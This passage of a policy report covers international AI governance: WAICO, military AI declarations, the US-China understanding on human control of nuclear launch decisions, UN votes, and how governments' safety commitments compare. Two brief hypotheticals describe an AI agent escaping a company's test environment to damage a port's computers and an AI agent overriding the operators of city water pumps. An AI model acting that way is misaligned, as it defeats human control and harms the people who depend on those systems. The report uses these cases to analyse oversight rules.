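Signing a treaty usually shows an intention to join, and ratification or acceptance makes the commitment binding. China ratified first, when the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, less than four months after the ceremony. On 18 November Russia published a government resolution accepting it, signed by Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin, according to the state outlet Vesti. The resolution instructs the foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, which suggests that China is the depositary, the state that keeps the original treaty and records who has joined.

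Two of the 38 founding members had therefore publicly completed their approval by late November. WAICO was not yet operating. When Guo announced China's ratification, he still referred to the "preparatory process" and to making the organisation operational. The Chinese summaries do not give the number of ratifications needed to bring the agreement into force.

### Chinese influence and unmet needs

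Critics see WAICO as a means for Beijing to shape the rules of AI. Caixin Global, a Chinese publication, describes the organisation as a sign of China's ambition to lead on global AI standards and infrastructure. China proposed WAICO, hosts it, recruited its members and ratified first. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW said that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" and has been gaining ground in Southeast Asia by helping countries there build their capacity.

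This influence could matter most in technical standards. If WAICO's members adopt rules that suit Chinese models and chips, their ministries and companies will find it easier to buy Chinese products and more expensive to switch. Support for open source would also favor Chinese products, because Chinese models are already the most downloaded. None of this requires bad faith, and American officials made a similar calculation at New Delhi when they offered developing countries financing for American AI.

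WAICO's founders argue that other venues have left out most of the world. Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the Global South's call, and a commentary in Economic Daily argued that developing countries are seriously under-represented while the technology advances faster than the rules. Guterres gave this argument some support in Shanghai when he said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". China also offered 5,000 training places over five years, AI application centres with groups such as ASEAN and the African Union, and its Mazu weather-warning system for 30 countries.

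At the conference, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, asked for help against online scams and human trafficking, which harm far more people in Southeast Asia today than runaway AI does. The AI summits have given safety problems of this kind little attention.

The UN and the New Delhi summit both gave capacity-building a great deal of attention, so it is too strong to say that other venues ignored it. Their main shortage is money, and China has announced no budget for WAICO. The founders also complain about fragmentation, but a new organisation outside the UN system adds to it. China responds that WAICO will respect the UN's central role and keep in contact with other bodies.

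WAICO is not yet a rival institution by Morse and Keohane's definition, because although a dissatisfied coalition founded it, it has no rules that conflict with those of an established institution. It could become a rival by setting its own standards. In the 2025 plan, China supported the International Telecommunication Union and the two main international standards organisations, so a separate WAICO standard on testing or security would be an early sign of competition.

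On frontier safety, WAICO cannot reach the American companies that the Chair's Statement seems to address, because the United States is not a member. The leading developers it could reach are mostly Chinese. Members that rely on DeepSeek or Qwen have an interest in knowing how those models were tested, and WAICO would give them a regular opportunity to ask. Whether they could insist on an answer depends on voting rules and duties that the official summaries omit.

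## Human control of weapons: military AI meetings and nuclear command

The AI summits, the UN's scientific panel and BRICS have all restricted themselves to civilian AI. China's Global AI Governance Initiative called for prudence in military AI, but Chinese officials omitted that call from their later Shanghai texts. Since 2022, the idea that people should stay in control of weapons has spread elsewhere. Large conferences have issued general declarations on military AI, and a few nuclear powers have made statements only about the decision to use nuclear weapons.

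### Three conferences and a shrinking list

The Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023, almost nine months before the Bletchley Park summit. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed its Call to Action. They agreed that armed forces should use AI in line with international law and with human oversight, and they invited states to write national policies. They did not prohibit any weapon or specify how much oversight is enough.

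In Seoul in September 2024, 61 governments endorsed a more detailed Blueprint for Action, which covers legal reviews, testing and the training of people who use military AI. In it, they also call for preventing anyone from using AI to spread weapons of mass destruction, and for keeping people in control of decisions on using nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed the Blueprint, but China, which sent a delegation, did not.

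By the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, the United States had dropped out as well. Delegates from 35 of the 85 participating countries endorsed a declaration with 20 principles, which stress human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and for decisions on the use of force, according to Particle News' *35 nations back military AI principles at REAIM Spain summit*. The text, called Pathways to Action, presents the benefits of military AI, such as better protection of civilians and less danger to soldiers, before the risks (REAIM, 2026). More governments joined after the summit, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* lists 45.

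| Text | Governments that endorsed it | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague Call to Action, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | No |
| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| Seoul Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No | No |
| A Coruña Pathways to Action, February 2026 | 45 | No | No | No |

Most of the 45 countries on the list are European. Only four are African (Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal) and only three are Latin American. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, the list includes Britain, France and Pakistan, but not the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel or North Korea.

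China and the United States probably left for different reasons. China's foreign ministry gave no specific objection to the Seoul Blueprint and referred reporters to China's own Initiative. China may have objected to the Blueprint because it was more demanding than the Call to Action, or because its hosts and co-hosts included South Korea, the Netherlands and Britain, all close to the United States. The United States refused after a change of president, and its refusal is consistent with the new administration's rejection of the Paris summit statement and the UN's scientific panel.

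### The American declaration

The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the summit in The Hague. It published a revised version in November 2023 and then recruited other governments to endorse it. A state that endorses the Declaration makes a public promise about its own armed forces, but nobody checks whether the state keeps that promise.

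The promises are more practical than those in the Call to Action. Senior officials should oversee the development and use of military AI in applications with serious consequences. Armed forces should give each system a clearly defined purpose, test it for that purpose throughout its life, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. For instance, a navy that buys an AI system to identify hostile ships should not use it to identify vehicles on land without testing it again.

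Neither China nor Russia endorsed the Declaration, so it spread mostly among countries that already cooperate with the American armed forces. These countries have good reason to follow the same rules as their partner, and their common interest in working together would explain much of the spread even if the norm itself had little appeal.

The first version, from February 2023, also contained a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. The United States removed it before November and gave no public explanation. States that want to abolish nuclear weapons may have been reluctant to endorse a sentence on the proper way to decide to use them. In Seoul, negotiators addressed this concern by adding that the sentence did not affect the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons.

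### One sentence about nuclear weapons

The commitment on nuclear weapons is older than any of these conferences. In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised, in a joint paper submitted to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. Britain had said in a defence policy paper the month before that its nuclear weapons would always remain under human political control. The United States repeated the joint promise in its Nuclear Posture Review that October.

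Almost the same words reappear in the first version of the Political Declaration and in the Seoul Blueprint. The sentence is specific, the 2022 paper came first, and all three texts are connected through the United States, which wrote the Declaration, and Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit. The wording clearly travelled from three nuclear powers to a conference where most participants had no nuclear weapons.

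China and Russia were harder to persuade. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the US State Department, publicly asked both to make the same promise. He called it "an extremely important norm of responsible behaviour", according to The News' *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. Dean suggested that all five permanent members of the UN Security Council could make the statement together.

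Later that month, on 14 May, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks on AI. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to such talks when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Neither side expected concrete results, according to RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies. The commentary proposed human control of nuclear weapons as a subject for later rounds. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

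Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later called this the two countries' first substantive joint statement on AI's risks to national security (*China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, 2026). Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a review of the talks, found their results modest and the nuclear understanding the most significant of them.

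The understanding shows that China had no fundamental objection to putting the principle in writing, although it had declined to endorse a text containing a sentence on nuclear weapons in Seoul two months earlier. Beijing may have preferred to make the promise as an equal of the United States instead of joining a list drawn up by American allies. The sentence it agreed to with the United States was also narrower than the one in the Seoul text.

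### What the shorter sentence leaves out

The 2022 promise covers everything critical to "informing" a nuclear decision as well as the decision itself, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision. Suppose an AI system reports that missiles are approaching and a president has ten minutes to respond. If the president ordered a launch without anyone checking the warning, that would satisfy the Lima sentence, because a human made the decision. The 2022 wording would also require a person to take part in assessing the warning.

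This difference matters because armed forces have more reason to use AI for sorting satellite and radar data than for launching missiles. A false warning that nobody questions could lead to the same result as a machine with launch authority. The published statement from Lima does not indicate whether China rejected the broader wording or the two sides chose the part they could agree on fastest.

Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes the understanding as a consensus that nuclear weapons are "always under human control" and as a clear red line for military AI. Read literally, this covers more than the decision to use the weapons. But it is the centre's description, and no known Chinese government text explains what such control would involve in warning systems or communications.

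American persuasion probably explains why China made a joint statement in 2024, but not why it held the view. The United States and its allies had committed to the norm first, American officials had asked China to accept it, and the talks gave them a channel. The Tsinghua centre and Brookings had also provided an unofficial channel through the dialogue on AI and security they have run since October 2019. But China had its own reasons to agree. In a position paper of December 2021, before the three Western powers made their joint promise, it had called for weapon systems to remain under human control. The Communist Party also guards its command of the armed forces closely and would be unlikely to hand the gravest military decision to software.

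There is no evidence that either country changed its conduct. Sullivan told reporters at the time that neither had been about to hand control of its nuclear weapons to AI, according to The Edge Singapore. The norm therefore described what the two governments were already doing. In December 2024 the US Congress adopted a statement of policy that the use of AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. The statement gives the norm some domestic support, but it put existing American practice into law. Both countries keep secret how their nuclear command works, so an outsider could not tell if either began to automate more of it.

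The promise could still be useful later. If, ten years from now, an officer or contractor proposes automating part of the launch process, opponents inside the government can point to the head of state's commitment. A norm is easier to establish against something nobody is doing than against a practice that armed forces already depend on.

### Government talks in 2026

The United States and China reached no further agreement on AI until May 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI (Tsinghua CISS, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, 2026). In the weeks before, former American officials and experts from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, had met Chinese counterparts in Beijing to discuss preventing accidental, mistaken or unauthorised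 nuclear use (NTI). Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

The United States made a more specific proposal on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and suggested a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The two sides kept export controls on chips out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Leaving them out probably helped, because China has long complained about them. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive.

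Trump and Xi approved the channel at their Washington summit a few days later. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). If an AI agent escaped from an American company's test environment and damaged a Chinese port's computers, Washington could use the channel to explain quickly that it had not ordered an attack. But the White House did not define "incident", so each government can decide that an embarrassing failure does not qualify (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

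The two governments published nearly identical accounts but used different names for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", and China's State Council announcing an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text does not. Because specialists use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, an American reader might think the dialogue is about hypothetical future machines, when both governments mean the AI that exists today.

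They also disagree about where the dialogue belongs. A reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, whether the arrangement's focus on safety and warnings meant that Beijing was moving towards a more limited American approach. Guo replied that China had always wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and was also willing to keep talking to the United States (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, supported diplomacy but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Both governments can accept bilateral talks because neither has to change its position on the UN to take part.

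Bessent wanted the dialogue to cover more than emergencies. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange on testing would be close to the Bletchley testing plan, which China did not join. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails, so it is unclear how much the exchange could affect American companies.

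### From nuclear weapons to "major military actions"

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If this is accurate, the norm has expanded from the use of nuclear weapons to war in general.

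Bessent gave several versions of the rule in one interview. One was that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and another was that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The first is broader. A drone that selects and attacks a single truck by itself would break it, but the attack might be too minor to break the second. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". An officer who approves a list of 500 targets in a minute is involved but has not judged any of them.

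The evidence for this agreement is weaker than for the one in Lima. It comes from an American official's television interview, and no Chinese account is known. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

Russia had a chance to join on the same day, when Vladimir Putin met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. The three issued a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks (Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismissed it as mostly old promises and commitments that protect its signatories from accountability. The declaration does not mention AI, as Vukovic (2026) noted in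 *Fotografije iz Shenzhena, ali ne puno više od toga*. A sentence on human control of nuclear decisions would have fitted the text, and two of the three governments had already accepted one. Its absence suggests that Russia objected or that nobody gave the subject priority.

### Votes at the United Nations

The REAIM hosts, the Netherlands and South Korea, also sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain, which the Assembly adopted in December 2024. Member states affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. China voted in favour, three months after declining to endorse the same sponsors' Seoul Blueprint. The resolution suited China better because it demanded less than the Blueprint and every UN member had a vote on it.

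| Subject of the resolution | Adopted | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Against |
| AI in the military domain | December 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 | For | Against |
| AI in nuclear command, control and communications | December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against | Against |

The United States changed its position between the second and third of these votes. In 2025 it also voted against a new resolution on autonomous weapons, though it had supported earlier ones.

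States without nuclear weapons sponsored the nuclear resolution to secure human control over systems that could start a nuclear war. The United States voted against it, although it had promised such control in 2022 and again in Lima. A government might accept a norm but reject a resolution that contains it for several reasons.

The most obvious is scope, because command, control and communications include early-warning satellites, radar and the links between headquarters and submarines. A government may be willing to keep a person in charge of the launch decision but want to use AI freely to find faults in a network or pick out a missile from background noise. Such a government would object to a text that treats AI anywhere in these systems as a danger.

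Nuclear powers also dislike other states telling them what to publish about their doctrine. The sponsors wanted them to state their policies on human control openly and treated the subject as part of the larger aim of nuclear disarmament. Other states could cite a yes vote to justify further demands the following year. Biden and Xi did not face these pressures in Lima, where they alone chose the words and no third country could ask follow-up questions.

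American opposition may have had little to do with nuclear weapons, given the administration's hostility to international rules on AI. Russia had also voted against the milder resolution on military AI, so its vote is consistent with a general dislike of new UN work on the subject.

The 118 votes in favour are equally hard to interpret. Nearly all came from governments without nuclear weapons, so the resolution required nothing of them. The votes show that the norm is popular, but Finnemore and Sikkink's point about critical states applies especially strongly here, since only nine governments can keep or break a promise about nuclear launch decisions.

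### Did the narrow norm spread further?

The record only partly supports the idea that a precise norm between two rivals spreads further among nuclear powers than a broad declaration. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. All except Russia have accepted human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the same four had endorsed a broad declaration, the Call to Action, in The Hague in 2023, so at its high point it had reached just as many of the five.

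Support for human control of nuclear decisions has lasted better than support for the REAIM texts. China stopped endorsing the REAIM texts in 2024 and the United States did so in 2026, leaving France and Britain. No government is known to have withdrawn its support for human control of nuclear decisions, and according to Bessent, Trump extended in Shenzhen a principle that Biden had agreed on in Lima. Few other AI norms have survived the change of administration in Washington.

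Precision may not be the cause of this. The nuclear promise was also easy to make, because no government wants to give up control of its most dangerous weapons and none was planning to. Limits on military AI in general are harder to accept. Armed forces are buying systems that find targets, steer drones and recommend strikes, and a government that limits its own use of them has to worry that an enemy will not. A precise norm against a weapon that both countries were deploying would be a much better test of whether precision matters, but they have not agreed on one.

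The talks themselves added only China, at Lima, because the United States, Britain and France had made the promise before any negotiation with Beijing. Russia remains outside, and India, Israel and North Korea have not taken part in these talks. Pakistan endorsed the A Coruña text, so of the two settings, only the conferences have reached a nuclear-armed state beyond the original five.

The conferences also gave governments without nuclear weapons a place to discuss how armies use AI, and the hosts turned that discussion into a UN resolution that won 159 votes. Negotiators in Seoul, in turn, took their sentence on nuclear weapons from the great powers. Wording passed between the two settings even as the largest powers were leaving one of them.

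Outsiders can verify only texts, endorsements and votes. Inspectors can count missile silos, but no agreement allows them to examine the software in a command centre, and a government could install or remove an AI component without any visible sign. The next opportunity for a clearer commitment is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, where Trump and Xi are due to meet again and could put the Shenzhen understanding in writing.

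## Which commitments both sides share, and what the shared words mean

The United States and China could agree in Lima on human control of nuclear decisions partly because the sentence they agreed on covered so little. The civilian texts have the same problem on a larger scale. Governments in rival venues have endorsed many of the same aims in similar words, but they may have committed to quite different things.

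### Twelve commitments in ten texts

In the table, "S" marks a specific duty, meaning that the text names who should act and describes a step they should take. "G" marks a general mention, including an aim that lacks a named actor or a step, or a promise only to discuss or study something. A dash means the commitment is absent. The marks measure only wording. All ten texts are voluntary, and the World Internet Conference (WIC) report contains only experts' proposals.

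| Commitment | Bletchley 2023 | China's Initiative 2023 | US-led UN text 2024 | Seoul companies 2024 | China-led UN text 2024 | Chinese companies 2024 | BRICS, Rio 2025 | WIC experts 2025 | New Delhi summit 2026 | Shanghai chair 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | G | G | S | – | – | G | G | G | – | G |
| Testing before release | G | G | S | S | G | S | – | G | – | – |
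| Risk tiers | G | G | – | – | – | – | – | G | – | G |
| Malicious use | G | G | S | S | – | – | S | S | – | G |
| Cross-border emergency response | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | S | – | G |
| Duties of frontier developers | S | – | – | S | – | – | G | G | – | S |
| Thresholds for stopping | – | – | – | S | – | G | – | G | – | – |
| Independent evaluation | G | G | G | S | – | – | G | S | – | – |
| Capacity-building | G | G | S | – | S | – | G | S | G | G |
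| Sovereignty or national autonomy | G | S | G | – | G | – | G | G | G | G |
| Human rights | G | – | S | – | G | – | G | G | – | – |
| Open source | – | G | G | – | G | G | G | G | G | G |

Some of these marks are close calls. China's Initiative has one of the strongest sentences on human control in any of the texts, but it gets only a G because it names developers without naming a step they should take. The Seoul rule on thresholds combines a trigger with a commitment to stop. The Chinese companies have only the first part, in the form of baselines, and the WIC experts have only the second. The Shanghai chair's S for frontier developers is generous, since companies may decide for themselves which guardrails are "necessary". China also included testing in its 2025 action plan, so its absence from the last column does not mean Beijing has given up the idea.

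All eight texts not written by companies mention capacity-building and national autonomy. No safety commitment appears in all eight. The most common ones, on human control and malicious use, appear in six each.

The American-led UN resolution, the Seoul company commitments and the WIC report contain 14 of the 20 specific duties. China co-sponsored the resolution, a Chinese company signed at Seoul, and mostly Chinese experts wrote the report, so the texts don't divide simply into a strict West and a vague China. The companies and experts could be specific because they didn't need the consent of dozens of governments. The resolution did need that consent, but it could be specific because it only "encourages" governments to act.

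### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security. English speakers often use "safety" for preventing accidents and harmful behaviour by an AI system, and "security" for protection against attackers, so a translator has to choose. At the start of the Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used "security", asking countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security". An English reader may think of hackers and armies, but *anquan* can also cover a chatbot that gives bad medical advice.

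Xi Jinping used the word "security" broadly in his Shanghai speech of July 2026. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs translation, he calls for monitoring and emergency systems to "strengthen the line of security" and keep AI under human control. In the next sentence he opposes "overstretching the national security concept", which is probably a complaint about export controls. Xi presents both as questions of security, though a government could want the emergency systems and still defend its export controls.

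This ambiguity can make a text easier to agree on. A week after the Shanghai conference, China hosted an AI forum of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a group that includes the United States. The Chinese version of APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026) encourages members to support open-source models with strong *anquan* safeguards, which could mean protections against hackers, dangerous answers, or both. In its English account of the forum, APEC (2026) described the goal as AI that is "secure, responsible and inclusive". English is not always clearer, since the New Delhi summit declaration also uses "security" without explaining it.

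Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure what officials mean by safety. They collected policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025 and recorded which words occur within 15 words of each other. A pair of words scores 0 if they occur together only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always occur together. "Safety" scores highest with "health" in the EU texts (0.52) and with "robustness" in the American texts (0.38), while *anquan* scores highest with "stability" in the Chinese texts (0.24).

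They conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary but govern different things. In their account, the EU certifies products, the United States improves system performance, and China keeps society stable. They call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that it would obstruct cooperation even if all three sincerely wanted it.

Their own counts support a weaker conclusion. Only 128 of the 2,294 Chinese word windows that contain *anquan* (less than 6 per cent) also contain "stability", and "testing" and "rights and interests" score almost as high. The American result is weaker still, because it appears to rest on a single use of "robustness". The word falls into exactly 15 windows, the number a single use would produce if the window moves one word at a time. The European link to health is much stronger, because "health" appears in 44 per cent of the windows that contain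 "safety".

### Four kinds of risk, two kinds of inclusion

"Risk" has at least four meanings in these texts:

- *Loss of control.* People can no longer direct or stop an AI system.
- *Misuse.* Someone uses a working system to do harm, for example to design a pathogen or commit fraud.
- *Social disorder.* AI spreads content that officials consider false, illegal or destabilising, a central concern of Chinese regulation.
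- *Exclusion.* A country cannot get the technology, or depends on foreigners for it.

The same test can serve two of these meanings. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese benchmark that checked what models would reveal about hazardous chemicals. Its designers at CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, classed this as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. They later renamed the wider category to refer to "red lines". American officials under President Biden asked how much a model would help someone trying to make a weapon, beyond what that person could already find online. A model that refuses to discuss banned chemicals might pass the Chinese test, yet still help a skilled user who never names one.

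Exclusion matters most in the Chinese and BRICS texts. In the Fudan University report *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, Yao (2026) warns of an "intelligence divide" that could leave developing countries supplying data, buying products and following other people's rules. Yao still treats security as a "bottom-line issue". But reducing one risk can increase another. If regulators delay a powerful model until testers have cleared it, they lower the risk of misuse but make countries without such a model wait longer for one.

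"Inclusive" is just as flexible. It can mean that every state gets access to AI and a say in the rules, or that AI respects the rights of everyone it affects. The Shanghai statement, which Jiemian published, focuses mainly on states, calling for "equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries". It also includes protections for personal information and workers' rights, but does not mention human rights.

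"Inclusion" can mean giving countries access to AI or protecting people from discrimination, and achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. A government could gain cheap access to a foreign model and use it to refuse housing to members of a minority. A country with excellent laws against discrimination may do nothing for a neighbour that has no data centres. The co-chairs of the UN's Global Dialogue tried to cover both meanings in their summary, which CADE describes as concerned with human rights as well as with developing countries' capacity "to develop, shape and govern AI".

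The Chinese developer Zhipu has used inclusion in a third way, as a safety measure. In a technical paper on an early model, which Siddiqui and colleagues examined, the company argued that widening access to language models was a better defence against their harms than restricting access. Many Western specialists in frontier risk would say the opposite about the most capable models.

### "Under human control" in three texts

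In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs translation, the sentence on human control in China's 2023 Initiative also calls on developers to make AI more explainable and predictable, and to build technologies that people can review and monitor. Control here is mainly a property of the product. A commentary carried by Asia News Network's *AI for good* linked the Initiative to "humanity's ability to press the stop button at critical moments". So at least some Chinese readers connected the Initiative with preventing disaster as well as with state supervision of companies.

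In the Shanghai statement of 2026, the phrase comes at the end of a list of regulatory measures, so control now looks like something governments achieve. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact relies instead on people being able to intervene and on independent checks of developers.

If an AI agent running a city's water pumps began to override its operators, the developer would have failed under the 2023 wording. Under the Shanghai wording, officials should have had an alarm and an emergency plan, but the developer's duties are unclear. Under the British proposal, the operators should have been able to intervene, and outsiders should have checked the developer's precautions beforehand. The three approaches are compatible, and a careful government would want all of them.

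None of the three texts covers an operator who deliberately uses the pumps to cut off a district, because the system is then under human control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the New Delhi summit that he wanted human control to be "a technical reality -- not a slogan", according to The Star's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit* (2026). The three texts fall short of that because they set no standard for control, such as how quickly an operator must be able to stop an agent or how reliably the stop must work in tests.

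### What larger studies have found

Coding a table of ten texts by hand involves a lot of judgement. Several researchers have compared larger collections, but their results depend heavily on which documents they chose.

*Moving beyond competition*, by Turobov, Coyle and Harding of Cambridge's Bennett School, analysed the largest collection, 714 documents from 2016 to March 2024. They used ChatGPT to help identify themes, reviewed the results by hand and mapped the links between themes. They found that the organisations' approaches to AI complemented one another and rarely conflicted. They recommended starting international cooperation in farming, education, cybersecurity, environmental monitoring and health care.

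Their finding provides little evidence about whether China and the West agree, because the documents include no Chinese, BRICS or AI summit texts. Just over half of the 714 documents came from the OECD, a fifth from NATO, only 63 from the UN and the rest from the World Trade Organization. A military alliance and a trade body have different jobs, so it is unsurprising that they do not contradict each other. The recommendation to begin with practical fields may still be sensible, but these documents cannot show that rival governments would accept it.

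Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, did include both sides. They scored 15 laws, declarations and institutions on their emphasis and combined the scores in a formula:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Each item counts for 0, 0.5 or 1. The EU's AI Act scores −2, the Bletchley Declaration −1, China's Initiative +1.5, and the BRICS statement and WAICO +2. The researchers see a second "pole" forming around sovereignty and development. In their sample, only the Initiative and WAICO combine that emphasis with membership open to every state. WAICO was still a proposal when they coded it.

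The formula partly creates the division it measures, because it subtracts safety from development and so treats the two as opposites. A text with strong clauses on rights, safety, sovereignty and development would score 0, and so would a text that mentioned none of them. The UN panel and Global Dialogue score exactly 0, and it is impossible to tell from the score alone which kind of text they have. Guey and colleagues published all their scores, which makes the work easy to check, and they acknowledge that other coders might disagree. Their map is a good guide to what each institution emphasises, but not to how much its texts say about safety.

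Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, coded 74 national strategies for their goals, methods and principles. Ethical use of AI appears as a principle in 68 and support for research in 71. Human rights appear as a goal in only 23, and fewer than 30 encourage public consultation. They call this "divergence-within-convergence", meaning that governments adopt the same broad language but differ on the measures that would put it into practice. They left out strategies that were not in English, so the sample underrepresents countries that publish only in other languages. But the pattern matches the ten texts, in which general mentions far outnumber specific duties.

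Siddiqui and colleagues made the closest comparison of the two AI powers. They read 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including company papers, in the original languages and coded 430 passages line by line. They excluded international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own public and companies, which makes the study a useful check on the diplomatic texts.

Researchers found strong agreement between the two sides on the need for transparency and reliable systems, moderate agreement on testing, audits and dangerous capabilities, and weak agreement on privacy, liability and what companies should disclose. Drafters of a Chinese safety standard added a reference to the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, then removed it from a later draft, so Chinese officials had evidently considered the subject despite its omission.

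Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents for this comparison in April 2024. For the American side, they relied heavily on President Biden's executive order on AI, which Donald Trump later revoked, so some of the agreement they found was with a policy that is no longer in force.

### What word-based methods miss

Computers can compare far more documents than people can, but not yet consistently. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) of Japan's AI Safety Institute had five language models compare Britain's AI safety research agenda with nine other documents, none of them Chinese. The models scored similarity from 0 to 5 on 15 subjects, such as red-teaming and data quality. The scores differed substantially between models.

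Three human experts then scored two of the pairs. They mostly agreed with one another, but the models' scores differed from theirs by between one and two points on average, which on a six-level scale could turn "partial overlap" into "largely aligned". The models were fairly small or open, so stronger ones might do better. Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models instead of relying on one.

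Comparing words would miss some things even if it were done perfectly. A word count would record "national security" as a concern in Xi's speech, although he was complaining that others invoke it too often. Counts also ignore legal force. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a statute can create a duty but leave its operation to later rules, while voluntary guidance may be more detailed but carry no penalty. A budget may matter more than either the statute or the guidance. Comparing texts also can't show whether a company withheld a model or an official trained anyone, so changes in conduct need a separate test.

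### Are the rules converging?

An article published by the World Internet Conference quotes Sam Daws, a senior adviser to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, as finding "a high degree of similarity" between EU, American and Chinese legislation on testing, safe deployment and monitoring, at least for AI in the real economy. The Chinese hosts had an interest in publishing that view, but some evidence supports it. Siddiqui and colleagues found that both American and Chinese documents called for evaluation before and after deployment, and for standard ways to do it. Shared definitions also support his view. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the EU's AI Act uses the OECD's definition of an AI system.

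The new US federal process for evaluating models is voluntary, so "legislation" is too strong a word for the American side. The EU and China have binding rules, but their officials check different things. European assessors examine whether a high-risk product meets legal requirements on health and rights. Chinese officials require providers to assess and register services, and pay close attention to what those services generate.

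Other writers describe two separate paths. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) summarises an analysis by a Chinese open-source research institute, which contrasts a Chinese approach based on the UN, open models and development with an American one based on export controls and small groups of allies. The institute counts five "structural divergences", including one between open supply chains and rival blocs. This account is flattering to Beijing, since China also protects its own industry. American officials would describe their approach as sharing technology with partners and keeping it from a military rival.

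But the same institute lists six areas where cooperation remains possible, including common technical standards for civilian AI and joint control of models that could help make biological weapons. It thus expects the two powers to differ most over trade and world order, and to find some common ground on extreme dangers.

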